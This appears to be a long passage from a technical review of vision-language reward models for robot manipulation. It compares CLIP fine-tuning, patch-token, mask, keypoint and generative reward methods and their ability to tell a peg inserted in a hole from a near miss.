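A crop can only use what the camera recorded. If the gripper hides the hole, the hole stays hidden in a closer crop. If the peg is 1 cm too close to the camera, its width in the 120-pixel window grows from about 28.2 to 28.7 pixels, the same 2% as before. Cropping may help more when a peg jams 1 mm above the bottom of the hole. The difference is 0.35 pixel in the shrunken frame and 0.75 pixel in the original, which the crop enlarges to 1.4 pixels. A trained classifier might detect that with a steady camera, but a higher-resolution camera, or one closer to the block, would help more.

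Cropping also leaves the goal text's embedding unchanged, so CLIP still has trouble with relations such as "inserted in" even when the peg and the hole fill the image. To distinguish this problem from the loss of detail, an engineer can repeat the linear classifier test on crops of inserted pegs and near misses. If the classifier failed on whole frames but succeeds on the crops, cropping made the needed information usable. If the image-text reward still ranks the same crops wrongly, a tighter crop is unlikely to fix it, and the engineer should use the classifier's output as the reward.

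## Region-level encoders and fine-tuning on robot images

One way to fix the image-text reward is to fine-tune the encoders on robot images. The image encoder still produces one vector per image, but fine-tuning can correct a goal-text embedding that points in the wrong direction. If fine-tuning also changes the image encoder, the image embedding may keep more detail. The other way is to score a marked region, separate patches or tracked objects instead of a single vector for the whole image.

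### Retraining the single vector

Shibata, Deguchi and Taguchi (2024), in *CLIP Feature-Based Randomized Control Using Images and Text for Multiple Tasks*, used CLIP to steer a robot arm without training a policy. The controller moves the arm slightly at random, measures whether the CLIP score rose, and then moves the arm in the direction that raises it. The score is the cosine similarity between the change in the image embedding over two consecutive frames and a text such as "open a drawer with a drawer handle", minus the change's similarity with the opposite text.

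For fine-tuning, they collected 100,000 simulated images and recorded how far the handle was from its target in each. They then trained CLIP on random pairs of images from the same task, so that a change toward the target matched the task text and a change away from it matched the opposite text. The table shows the results for ViT-B/32. Text accuracy is the share of image pairs for which the score had the right sign, so guessing would give 50%.

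| Task | Text accuracy, original | Text accuracy, fine-tuned | Task success, original | Task success, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 50% | 94% | 59% | 93% |
| Open drawer | 49% | 95% | 22% | 94% |
| Close door | 55% | 97% | 96% | 99% |
| Open door | 63% | 94% | 17% | 82% |
| Close window | 52% | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Open window | 68% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Chair under table (real robot) | 66% | 89% | 43% | 83% |
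| Box next to box (real robot) | 48% | 95% | 27% | 80% |

Both measures rose together, most clearly for opening the drawer and the door. But the original CLIP closed the door in 96% of trials even though its text accuracy was barely above chance, so its score can't have contributed much there. The controller also pulls the arm toward the handle, using the handle's true position from the simulator, and that may be enough to shut the door.

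These tasks are also much coarser than the peg task. The box counted as placed if it was within 5 cm of the right position, which is five times the distance between success and the near miss in the peg task. On the real robots, a motion-capture system measured the object's position, and the object was rigidly attached to the robot. The score measures change between frames, so high text accuracy doesn't show that fine-tuned CLIP can judge from one image whether a task is finished.

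Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, scored single images, and on tasks that were absent from the fine-tuning data. They took SigLIP 2, a newer image-text encoder, and fine-tuned it on 132 expert demonstrations from Meta-World, once for each of six training objectives. The simplest was a triplet loss. For an earlier image x_i and a later image x_j from one demonstration, and a task text v, it is

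$$L = \max\big(0,\; S(v, x_i) - S(v, x_j) + \alpha\big)$$

where S is the similarity score. The loss reaches zero once the later image scores higher than the earlier one by a margin of α. The other objectives came from earlier robot-learning models, including R3M and LIV.

The evaluation used three held-out tasks: pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door. One test compared pairs of moments from random and poor attempts to see whether the moment with the higher simulator reward also got the higher score. The other measured how closely the scores followed the order of frames in expert demonstrations, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

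| Fine-tuning objective | Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation with expert progress |
|---|---|---|
| None (original SigLIP 2) | 46.9% | −0.18 |
| LIV | 52.1% | 0.34 |
| R3M | 66.4% | 0.61 |
| Triplet | 68.9% | 0.63 |

The triplet loss did best on average, but its lead over R3M was small. Fine-tuning made a larger difference than the choice of objective, since the original encoder ranked pairs no better than chance. For one camera on the button task, the original encoder's correlation was −0.73, so its score mostly fell as the robot approached success. No objective gave a usable signal along expert demonstrations of opening the door. When Roy and colleagues averaged the scores from three cameras, the door correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14.

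All the fine-tuning images came from successful demonstrations, so the loss never compared a peg in the hole with a peg beside it. A late frame from a failed attempt could easily score as high as one from a successful attempt.

### Finer detail or familiar scenes

Fine-tuning could help by making the embedding record finer detail, or by adapting the encoder to the robot, the table and the camera. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation.

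In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CLIP on robot videos and added the resulting reward to the simulator's success signal to train policies on 25 Meta-World tasks. The average success rate was 58% with the success signal alone. It rose to 78% with a reward model trained on 3,600 videos from the same simulator, but only to 63% with one trained on 698,000 episodes from real robots in other places. With standard errors of 4 points, that 5-point gain is uncertain.

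The simulator videos also showed the tasks the policies later had to learn, so familiarity with the tasks could explain part of this. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the reward model on 40 Meta-World tasks and tested it on six others. Average success was 72%, compared with 41% for the success signal alone, so footage of the simulator helps even when it doesn't include the task.

The held-out tasks in Roy and colleagues' study had a similar advantage. At three per task, 132 demonstrations cover 44 of Meta-World's 50 tasks, so the training data probably included closing the same drawer and door.

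A direct test would be to train two linear classifiers to tell inserted pegs from near misses, one on the original image embeddings and one on the fine-tuned embeddings. If both do equally well on new scenes, fine-tuning has only aligned the text with information that was already there. If the second does better, fine-tuning has added detail to the embedding.

Alakuijala and colleagues also found that when they encoded the video and the text separately and compared the two vectors by cosine similarity, the video vector lost too much information about whether the task was complete. They replaced the cosine with a small transformer that takes the frame vectors and the text vector together and outputs a score. The transformer still receives one vector per frame, so it can't recover details that the frame's vector lacks.

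Their training data included failed attempts, because a model can otherwise match a video to its caption just by recognizing the objects. But they made the failures by replacing most of the demonstrator's actions with random ones, which would rarely produce a near miss, such as a peg standing a centimeter from its hole. An engineer fine-tuning a reward for the peg would have to collect near misses deliberately.

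### Marking a region with a mask

*Alpha-CLIP* (2023) lets an engineer tell the encoder which part of the image matters. A mask accompanies the image, with a value of 1 for every pixel in the region and 0 elsewhere. In ordinary CLIP, a linear map W turns the color values p_k of patch k into a patch token. Alpha-CLIP adds a second map A for the mask values m_k of the same patch:

$$z_k = W p_k + A\, m_k$$

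The weights that process the mask start at zero, so before training the model ignores the mask and behaves exactly like CLIP. Training then adjusts the whole image encoder while the text encoder stays fixed. In a tenth of the training samples, the mask covers the entire image, which preserves the model's ability to represent full scenes.

The output is still one vector, so it can replace CLIP's pooled embedding in an image-text reward. Unlike a tight crop, a mask keeps the surroundings in the image, but it doesn't enlarge the peg, which stays 7 pixels wide in a 224-pixel input. For the goal "a peg inserted in a hole", the mask would have to cover both the peg and the hole. If a segmentation model draws a new mask for every frame, small changes in the mask's outline can change the reward even when nothing in the scene moves.

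Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024) tried to adapt Alpha-CLIP to robots in *Robotic-CLIP*, using about 309,000 videos of people and robots handling objects. For every frame, a detector and a segmentation model produced masks for the nouns in the caption. The researchers kept both of Alpha-CLIP's encoders frozen and trained only an adapter, which computes a vector from a frame before the action and a frame after it. This vector replaces the verb in the text encoder's input.

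This design leaves Alpha-CLIP's image embeddings unchanged, so they can't contain any finer detail. It changes only the text embedding, which would be awkward in a reward because the goal embedding would depend on the frames it is used to score.

In the robot experiment, Nguyen and colleagues swapped the CLIP model inside LIV, which language-conditioned policies used to represent images and instructions. They measured how often the policies succeeded in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen.

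| Model inside LIV | Policy success rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.3% ± 0.8 |
| Alpha-CLIP | 12.6% ± 4.5 |
| Robotic-CLIP | 13.3% ± 4.1 |

These are policy success rates, not measurements of how accurately a reward ranks states. Even the best policies failed almost seven times out of eight. Almost all of the improvement came with Alpha-CLIP, and the robot videos added another 0.7 points, which is far less than the uncertainty. The masks may explain the improvement, but Alpha-CLIP also had training that CLIP lacked. Running Alpha-CLIP with a mask over the whole image would separate the two effects.

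### Comparing patches one by one

A vision transformer computes a vector for every patch, so a reward could use those vectors directly. But CLIP's training compares only the pooled image embedding with captions, so the patch vectors may not align with text embeddings. Methods that use patch vectors therefore often replace the goal text with a goal image, or train a small network to interpret the vectors.

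Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, used a goal image. Their system learns to predict how the patch tokens of DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, will change after each action. It then searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal. If ẑ_k is the predicted token for patch k and g_k is the token at the same position in the goal image, the cost is

$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{z}_k - g_k \rVert^2$$

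Replacing DINOv2's patch tokens with its class token lowered the same planner's success rate from 90% to 44% on a task that requires pushing a block precisely into position. The share of trials in which a simulated arm reached its target fell from 92% to 60%. In a simple maze, where a rough position is enough, the success rate only fell from 98% to 96%.

This is good evidence for using patches in planning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the distance measure. The predictive model changed along with the encoder, and it predicted class tokens less accurately than patches. When the researchers decoded its predictions for the pushing task into pictures, the error was 0.039 with the class token and 0.007 with patches. The class-token planner may therefore have failed because of bad predictions, even if distances between true class tokens would have been adequate. Computing both distances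 on the same recorded frames would settle this.

The sum over patches also brings back part of the dilution problem because it gives every patch the same weight, although changes in different patches can't cancel out as they can in an average of the tokens. In an invented example, a near miss differs from the goal image by 1 in the patch with the peg and matches it everywhere else, so its squared differences sum to 1. In a real success, the peg matches but the arm is slightly out of place, and ten arm patches each differ by 0.4. The sum is then 10 × 0.16 = 1.6, so the success scores worse than the near miss.

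Using the largest single difference instead of the sum gives the right order here (0.4 against 1), but a mug anywhere in the image could then determine the reward. Restricting the sum to patches around the hole removes the mug and most of the arm, but not the hand.

### Patches in policies, and newer encoders

*Patch Policy* (2026) compared patch tokens with pooled vectors in otherwise identical policies. In one simulated task with several cubes, the policy put an average of 1.73 cubes in place with patch tokens, compared with 0.21 with either the class token or an average of the patches. On the LIBERO Goal tasks, the choice made little difference, with success rates of 98% and 99%.

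The study's closest match to the peg task was a real robot plugging in a power cable with a tolerance of about 2 mm. The policy with patch tokens fully inserted the plug in 14 of 20 trials, and the one with the class token did so in 12. That difference could easily be chance. The class-token policy's 12 successes suggest that a pooled embedding can support precise insertion when a policy learns how to use it.

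SigLIP 2 was designed to produce better dense features, which should suit a patch-based reward. But in *Patch Policy*, its patch tokens gave worse results than those of DINOv2 and WebSSL, two encoders trained on images alone. The paper suggests that aligning images with language loses some of the geometric detail that manipulation needs. The evidence on SigLIP 2 as a robot reward comes from Roy and colleagues, who tested only the pooled embedding and found it no better than guessing before fine-tuning. Neither study tested FG-CLIP, which learns from captions for regions of an image, so they don't show how well it would work as a robot reward.

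*HIVE-Bench* (2026) evaluates patch tokens from a range of encoders, including models that answer questions about images. In its setup, these models process the images before the instruction, so the image tokens don't depend on the instruction and can't emphasize the peg when the goal mentions it.

### A reward network that reads every patch

*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, March 2026) builds a reward from patch tokens. The model takes two 512-by-512-pixel images, one from a camera on the gripper, and a sentence describing the goal. A frozen DINOv3 encoder divides each image into 1,024 patches. The method discards the class token, compresses each patch token from 384 numbers to four, joins these numbers in a fixed order and passes them to a small network. The goal sentence rescales and shifts the signals inside this network, which outputs a single score.

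The peg from the running example would be about 16 pixels wide at this resolution, as wide as one patch. Because the network receives the patches separately, it can learn to give the patch with the peg a large weight, so averaging doesn't dilute the peg's signal.

The training data came from 24 simulated tasks, mostly from Meta-World+. It contained 770 episodes and about 810,000 images, with a reward computed from the simulator's exact state at each step. Training compared pairs of moments and penalized the model for giving the higher score to the one with the lower reward. Krack and colleagues included random as well as expert behavior, so the model also learned from states that a demonstration would never reach. This is an advantage over Roy and colleagues' fine-tuning data.

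On new episodes of the training tasks, the model ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when their rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. Surprisingly, accuracy fell for larger differences. Krack and colleagues explain that two states can look alike but have very different rewards, and that the model can't identify the exact frame in which an object slips from the gripper. Near misses pose the same difficulty, which remained even with two cameras, high resolution and separate patches.

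The model was trained on opening a drawer but not on closing one, and it did poorly on closing. It ranked 51% of pairs correctly, compared with 93% for opening. Some of the drop comes from the simulator's reward for closing a drawer, which is nearly always zero or one and so makes random behavior hard to rank. On expert episodes, the rank correlation fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72.

They then trained policies on eight of the training tasks, with the simulator's success signal as the main reward. The model supplied a potential φ, and at each step the policy received an extra reward of

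$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

where s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. Most of the eight tasks were solvable with this extra reward or with the simulator's own detailed reward, but not with the success signal alone. Assembly, the task most like peg insertion, defeated all three.

With γ = 1, the extra rewards over an episode add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so a policy can't collect more by waiting beside the hole, as it could in the invented example from the first section. In theory, this form of reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Krack and colleagues say the guarantee doesn't apply to their model, because an image shows only part of the state. That seems too cautious for a simulator with a fixed camera setup, where the state determines the image and therefore the potential. But the guarantee only preserves the best policy under the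 main reward, which here came from the simulator. On a real table, the robot would need some other way to detect success.

### Rewards from tracked objects

A reward can also use an object's measured position and skip the embedding altogether. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) describes one for a robot that has to bring an object into view. Part of its reward depends on the distance D, in pixels, between the center of the detected object's box and a target point:

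$$r = 1 - \tanh\left(\frac{10\,D}{1000}\right)$$

In the original camera frame, a peg 1 cm to the side of the hole is 7.5 pixels from where it should be. This formula would give it 0.925, compared with 1 for a peg in the right place. An error of one pixel in the detected position changes the reward by only 0.01, so a reasonably steady detector could distinguish the two positions. Another part of the reward grows with the object's visible area, but only above 1,000 pixels. A peg 15 pixels wide and 30 long covers 450 pixels, so that part would stay constant.

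Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026), in *GORDON*, let a network learn which positions matter. It represents each frame as a graph, with a node for every detected object and the distances between objects as connections. Each node holds the object's class and bounding box. A graph neural network turns the nodes into vectors and combines them with the weights

$$w_i = \big(1 + (\alpha - 1)\,\text{active}_i\big)\,\big(1 - \text{robot}_i\big)$$

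An object becomes active once it has moved by more than a set fraction of its own size, and its weight then changes from 1 to α. The robot's weight is always zero. The reward is the negative distance between the combined vector and the average combined vector at the end of the demonstrations.

This addresses dilution, because an object's weight no longer depends on its area. If the peg and the block are the only objects besides the robot, the peg gets half the weight before it moves and more than half afterward. By comparison, if the 49 patches of ViT-B/32 had equal weights, the peg's patch would get 2%. The arm, which dominates most embeddings, gets no weight.

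On four long simulated tasks, policies succeeded 74.4% of the time on average, about 35 points more than with the best learned alternative and 25 points more than with a hand-written reward. The system also splits each task into stages and trains a separate policy for each, so the object weights may not explain most of that gain. Protopapa and colleagues found that distance alone could be ambiguous near the end of a task, because a failed state may lie close to the goal. They added a classifier that gives a bonus for success, but its negative examples are earlier frames of successful demonstrations, and a near miss may not resemble any of them.

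### Keypoints

A keypoint is a tracked point on an object, such as the tip of a shoe. Two keypoints on a peg show its tilt as well as its position. In *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation*, Patel, Yin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the reward. Given an instruction and a photograph with numbered keypoints, the model writes a short program that computes the keypoints' target positions in 3D. The reward rises as the keypoints approach those targets. The researchers compared this with rewards based on each object's position and rotation angles, using four tasks with shoes and books. The table shows averages over the tasks.

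| Who wrote the reward | Keypoints, simulation | Position and angles, simulation | Keypoints, real robot | Position and angles, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 89% | 89% | 78% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 32% | 65% | 25% |

Keypoints gave no real advantage when a person wrote the reward, so they don't seem to make the reward more precise. They help because GPT-4o specified goals much more reliably with points than with angles.

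A program could require the peg's lower end to be within a few millimeters of the bottom of the hole, which would reject the near miss even if CLIP's embeddings of the two images were almost the same. But Patel and colleagues trained the policies in simulation, where the positions are exact. They first had to film each object from all sides to build a 3D model, and on the real robot they tracked its pose with cameras. Their results therefore don't show how a policy would exploit tracking errors if it trained on a real table. In *Affordance-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Visual Prompting*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained on a real robot with rewards based on keypoints chosen by a vision-language model. They report that these rewards made learning more efficient and led to successful policies within 30,000 steps of online training.

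### Choosing the region, and what stays hidden

Each of these methods needs to find the relevant part of the scene. If the block and camera are fixed, a person can mark the patches around the hole once. For changing scenes, *SegDAC* (2025), a method for training policies, needs only a short list of words such as "robot", "cube" and "background". A detector draws boxes for those words, and a segmentation model outlines what is inside them. A wrong label doesn't affect the outline, because the segmentation model uses only the box, but if the detector misses the peg, the peg gets no segment.

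GORDON's activity rule reduces the need to choose because it gives more weight to any object that moves, though that would include a mug the arm knocks over. A language model can choose the keypoints, but it could pick the wrong end of the peg, and the policy would then learn the wrong goal. Checking the choice once before training is still far less work than programming a reward for each task.

Better regions don't help when the gripper covers the contact. The mask then outlines the gripper or is empty, and the patch tokens over the hole encode the gripper instead. Krack and colleagues acknowledge that their model can give two different states the same reward when the images are identical, and they suggest adding memory. A tracker can use earlier frames to estimate where a covered peg is, but the estimate may be wrong if the peg slips while it is out of view.

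Removing the robot from the representation can discard useful evidence, such as the height of the gripper when it covers the peg. GORDON can't use that height because it gives the robot no weight. A keypoint reward could include it, since the robot's joint readings already provide it.

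## Reward models that answer questions about the image

Much recent work replaces the similarity score with an answer from a generative vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model receives frames from an episode and a question such as "Is the peg in the hole?" Its answer, either a yes or no or a progress score, is the reward.

These models still cut each image into patches, but they don't reduce the image to one vector. The language model receives many image tokens together with the task text, and its attention can give the peg's patch a large weight because the question mentions a peg. In principle, this avoids the dilution caused by pooling. The reward also no longer depends on the direction of a goal text's embedding, so the words "inserted in" have a better chance of affecting it.

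Asking a question about the frames can't add information they lack, such as a contact that the gripper covers or the camera angle doesn't show. Low resolution is also still a problem. One of the systems below shrinks its frames to 224 by 224 pixels, which would leave the peg about 7 pixels wide, as in CLIP.

### Progress scores from shuffled frames

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced GVL, an early method of this kind. GVL uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro without any robot training. It takes 30 frames from a video and prompts the model to estimate the completion percentage for each frame in shuffled order, given that the first scene is 0% complete. Without shuffling, the model tended to give steadily rising percentages for every video, including failures.

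Ma and colleagues measured how well the percentages matched the true order of frames in expert videos, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. GVL averaged 0.74 on RT-1, a large set of robot demonstrations, but only −0.08 when the model received the frames one at a time. An image-text reward also scores frames one at a time. Replacing its pooled vector with many tokens would not have been enough here, because the model also needed other frames for comparison.

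This makes the study's comparison with LIV, a CLIP-type model fine-tuned on human videos, harder to interpret. On robot datasets with written goals, LIV's scores were no better than random and GVL's were much better. But LIV scored each frame alone, so GVL's advantage may have come from using the whole video and not from the richer image input.

Poor camera views explain some of GVL's low scores. Its average on DROID, a large collection of household robot videos, was −0.01. Ma and colleagues inspected the low-scoring videos and found many in which the camera missed the robot's motion or something blocked the arm or the objects. On two real tasks, weighting the training data by GVL's scores lowered success, from 6 to 4 out of 10 trials for opening a drawer and from 7 to 4.67 for removing gears. They attribute these results to the overhead camera's low resolution, which is plausible, but they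 didn't test this by repeating the tasks with a sharper image.

GVL can also detect success, by accepting an episode when its scores match the frame order well enough. In simulation, it was right 75% of the time when given one example, compared with 62% for asking the model directly whether the robot succeeded. The paper lists a precision of 33% and a recall of 73% for the direct question, but these figures don't fit a dataset in which about half the episodes were successes. With 500 successes and 500 failures, they would require about 740 false positives, more than the number of failures. Swapping precision and recall gives an accuracy of 60%, close to the published 62%, so the column labels are probably reversed. If so, GVL with one example accepted 85% of the successes but also about 36% of the failures, far too many for reinforcement learning.

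### RoboReward

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to score robot videos. Their main source, the Open X-Embodiment collection, consists of successful demonstrations, so they had to create failures. One method keeps the video and changes the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. The other keeps the instruction and cuts off the end of the video. They also added RoboArena, a set of robot trials with natural failures and scores from people.

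Each example has a score from 1 to 5. A 5 means the final state meets every requirement, and a 4 means it misses one minor requirement. The training set has 45,072 examples. The test set has 2,831, each checked by a person.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, but froze its image encoder. Training could therefore change how the language model used the image tokens but couldn't add detail to them. The team then tested 22 models available by the end of 2025, so newer models may do better.

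The table shows the average error in points on the five-point scale. Lee and colleagues don't break the error down by camera view, object size or type of failure, but they list the error and camera perspective for each dataset. The two camera columns are averages of those errors. The last two columns each show one dataset that includes insertion, one with coffee capsules and gears and the other with objects of different shapes.

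| Model | All data | RoboArena | External camera (17 datasets) | Robot's own camera (5 datasets) | Capsules and gears | Shape insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 1.07 | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
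| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

All five models had larger errors with the robot's own camera than with external cameras, but the datasets also differ in robots and tasks. Excluding a single dataset, in which two arms handle a towel, lowers RoboReward 8B's error with the robot's own camera to 0.52, below its error with external cameras.

RoboReward 8B had the lowest error overall, but GPT-5 mini and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did clearly better on both insertion datasets. Their low errors don't show that they can recognize a near miss, because most failures in these datasets come from changed instructions or shortened videos. In the peg task, the instruction stays the same and the peg ends up a centimeter from the hole. A shortened video of a successful demonstration might show the peg above the hole, but is unlikely to show it standing beside the hole.

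Training on the made-up failures also did little to help the model judge natural ones. Without the made-up failures, the smaller RoboReward model's overall error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but its error on RoboArena was about the same (0.80 without them and 0.81 with them). Lee and colleagues conclude that the extra failures help the model generalize to more robots and scenes. Another possible reason for the improvement is that most of the other test sets contain failures made in the same way.

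The benchmark probably understates the problem of occlusion too. Its automatic check rejects videos in which the details needed to judge success aren't visible. This is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but a robot in training can't discard the episodes in which its gripper covers the hole.

### Training robots with RoboReward

Lee and colleagues used the scores to improve a policy on a real arm, with one reward at the end of each episode. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

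| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward worked on these tasks, although a plush toy and a drawer are much larger than the peg. The two models also ranked in the same order here as on the benchmark. In earlier simulated tests, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained with it.

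Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 also made mistakes. It gave a 5 to an episode in which the gripper came down to the right of the drawer's handle and the drawer stayed closed. It also gave a 5 to an episode in which the monkey was still hanging above the towel, but only a 2 to one in which the drawer opened.

When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe the first video, its answer included fingers closing around the handle and a pull that never happened. They suggest that the model fills gaps in the visual input with a typical sequence of events. The description came from a separate question, so it doesn't prove why the score was wrong. The caption model that described an untouched peg as partly inserted made a similar mistake. This kind of error would be especially harmful for the peg, because an insertion usually follows when a gripper descends toward a hole.

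### Tuning the question

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, try to reduce false positives by rewriting the question given to the reward model. Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the model itself unchanged and needs only three to ten successful demonstrations, with each frame labeled as task done or not done. It cuts each demonstration into clips that end at different moments and uses those that end before the task is done as examples of failure.

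A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, its error rates and some of the clips that the reward model got wrong, then proposes a new instruction. The method keeps the new instruction p if it raises

$$\hat{O}(p) = \mathrm{TNR}(p) + 0.01\,\mathrm{TPR}(p)$$

where TNR is the share of failures that the model rejects and TPR is the share of successes that it accepts. The small weight makes the method very strict. Removing one percentage point of false positives is worth as much as accepting every success instead of none.

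The table shows how often Qwen3-VL 8B accepted clips before and after tuning.

| Task | Successes accepted, before | Successes accepted, after | Failures accepted, before | Failures accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 100% | 68.8% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 41.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Put a square nut on a square peg | 33.3% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0% |

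The false positives disappeared, but the method used these same clips for tuning. On the two tasks most like peg insertion, the tuned model also rejected at least 85% of the successes. All the failure examples came from earlier moments in successful demonstrations, so the table doesn't show how the model would judge a nut lying beside its peg.

The nut task also shows that a reward model with a low false positive rate on demonstrations can still reward failures during training. The model had accepted only 5.3% of the failures in the demonstrations. But when Gumbsch and colleagues trained a policy with the original instruction and a reward at every step, the policy collected more and more reward without ever putting the nut on the peg.

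Training policies with the tuned instructions raised success by up to 40 percentage points on four Meta-World tasks, including the nut task. It also helped on the can and the square nut, even though the model had accepted so few successes on the demonstrations. As in the earlier experiments with random reward errors, a policy can learn despite many false negatives.

RoboReward led to no meaningful success in the Meta-World tests, even after Gumbsch and colleagues tried three ways of scaling its scores. They suspect its training on real robots doesn't transfer to simulated images. RoboCLIP, which compares video embeddings, also failed.

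Some tuned instructions rely on details that have little to do with the task. One for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a green dot to be visible near the spout. Two for closing a box require the box to be off the table. These cues matched the demonstrations, but a policy could learn to produce them without doing the task. The green dot is also absent on a real table.

On a real robot, a policy trained with the method put a lid on a pot about as well as one trained with a hand-written success test. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than with the original instruction. But the test accepted any gripper position within 2.5 cm of the target horizontally and 3.5 cm vertically. A peg a centimeter from its hole would be well inside that tolerance.

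### Comparing states from several cameras

The reward model in Robo-Dopamine estimates how much progress the robot made between two moments of an episode, a "before" state p and an "after" state q. It receives the task text and images of the start, the goal, p and q. Its accuracy improved with several camera views.

Tan and colleagues built the training labels from videos that people had divided into stages. Each stage counts for the same share of the total progress Φ, which runs from 0 to 1. A brief insertion can therefore count for as much as a long approach. The label for a pair of states is

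$$H(p,q) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\Phi(q)-\Phi(p)}{1-\Phi(p)} & \text{if } q \text{ is later than } p \\[2ex] \dfrac{\Phi(q)-\Phi(p)}{\Phi(p)} & \text{if } q \text{ is earlier than } p \end{cases}$$

Going from 98% to 100% gets a label of 1, the same as completing the whole task from the start, so training strongly pushes the model to detect small gains near the end. Going back from 100% to 98% gets a label of only −0.02, so the push to detect small losses there is much weaker.

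At each step, the method averages three estimates of progress, which compare the current state with the previous state, the start and the goal. Only the comparison with the previous state magnifies small steps near the end. An optional check compares the estimates from the start and the goal, and gives the update little weight when they disagree. This should catch some unfamiliar states in which the model is unreliable, but not a near miss that looks like success, because both estimates will then be high.

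The model learned from about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people. Tan and colleagues adapted it to a new task with one demonstration, then used it to train a policy whose success rate rose from almost zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of robot time. They plotted its reward during a difficult insertion on a real robot. The reward dropped sharply when the robot inserted the part incorrectly or misaligned it, and became high only near the end. This is the most direct sign in these studies that a generative reward can reject near misses, but the plot covers only one attempt.

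### Speed and cost

A generative model is much slower per frame than CLIP. At the speeds from the Reward-Zero test, scoring a 100-frame episode takes half a second with CLIP and more than three minutes with the caption pipeline.

Gumbsch and colleagues avoid most of this extra time by querying the model only once per episode. They give it five frames and allow only the answers "0" or "1", which made it about ten times faster than their starting version. Training a policy in Meta-World then took 1.5 hours, the same as with the simulator's own reward. It took 5 hours with GVL and 3 hours with RoboCLIP, so an embedding reward isn't always faster. Before training starts, tuning the instruction takes another 1.5 to 4 hours per run.

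A single reward at the end gives the robot no guidance during the task. Gumbsch et al. and Lee et al. both compensated by training the policy with demonstrations. Robo-Dopamine gives a reward at every step, but each reward requires three comparisons, and each comparison uses four sets of images, or eight images with two cameras.

### Whether the problem is solved

Generative reward models have reduced the problem, at least for tasks with large objects. They can train real robots without a hand-written reward, and they don't have to compress the whole scene into one vector. But none of these studies measures how much dropping that vector helps on its own, because the models also differ in size, training data and the number of frames they receive.

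A poor view still hides the contact, and the model may now base its answer on a plausible event that the image doesn't show. Tuning reduces errors on the kinds of failure in the training data, but that data rarely includes the near misses that a policy will produce.

The missing comparison would vary object size, occlusion and camera view separately. A simulator could render matched pairs of inserted pegs and near misses, as in the test proposed for distractors. The experimenter would change the peg's width in pixels with the view fixed, then cover more of the peg and hole in steps with the size fixed, and then move the camera. CLIP, a trained classifier and a generative model would all score the same frames.

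The test should include pairs of images in which the gripper hides every difference between success and a near miss. No model can tell such images apart, so the share of these pairs for which a generative model answers "yes" to both would measure how often it rewards an insertion that the image doesn't show.
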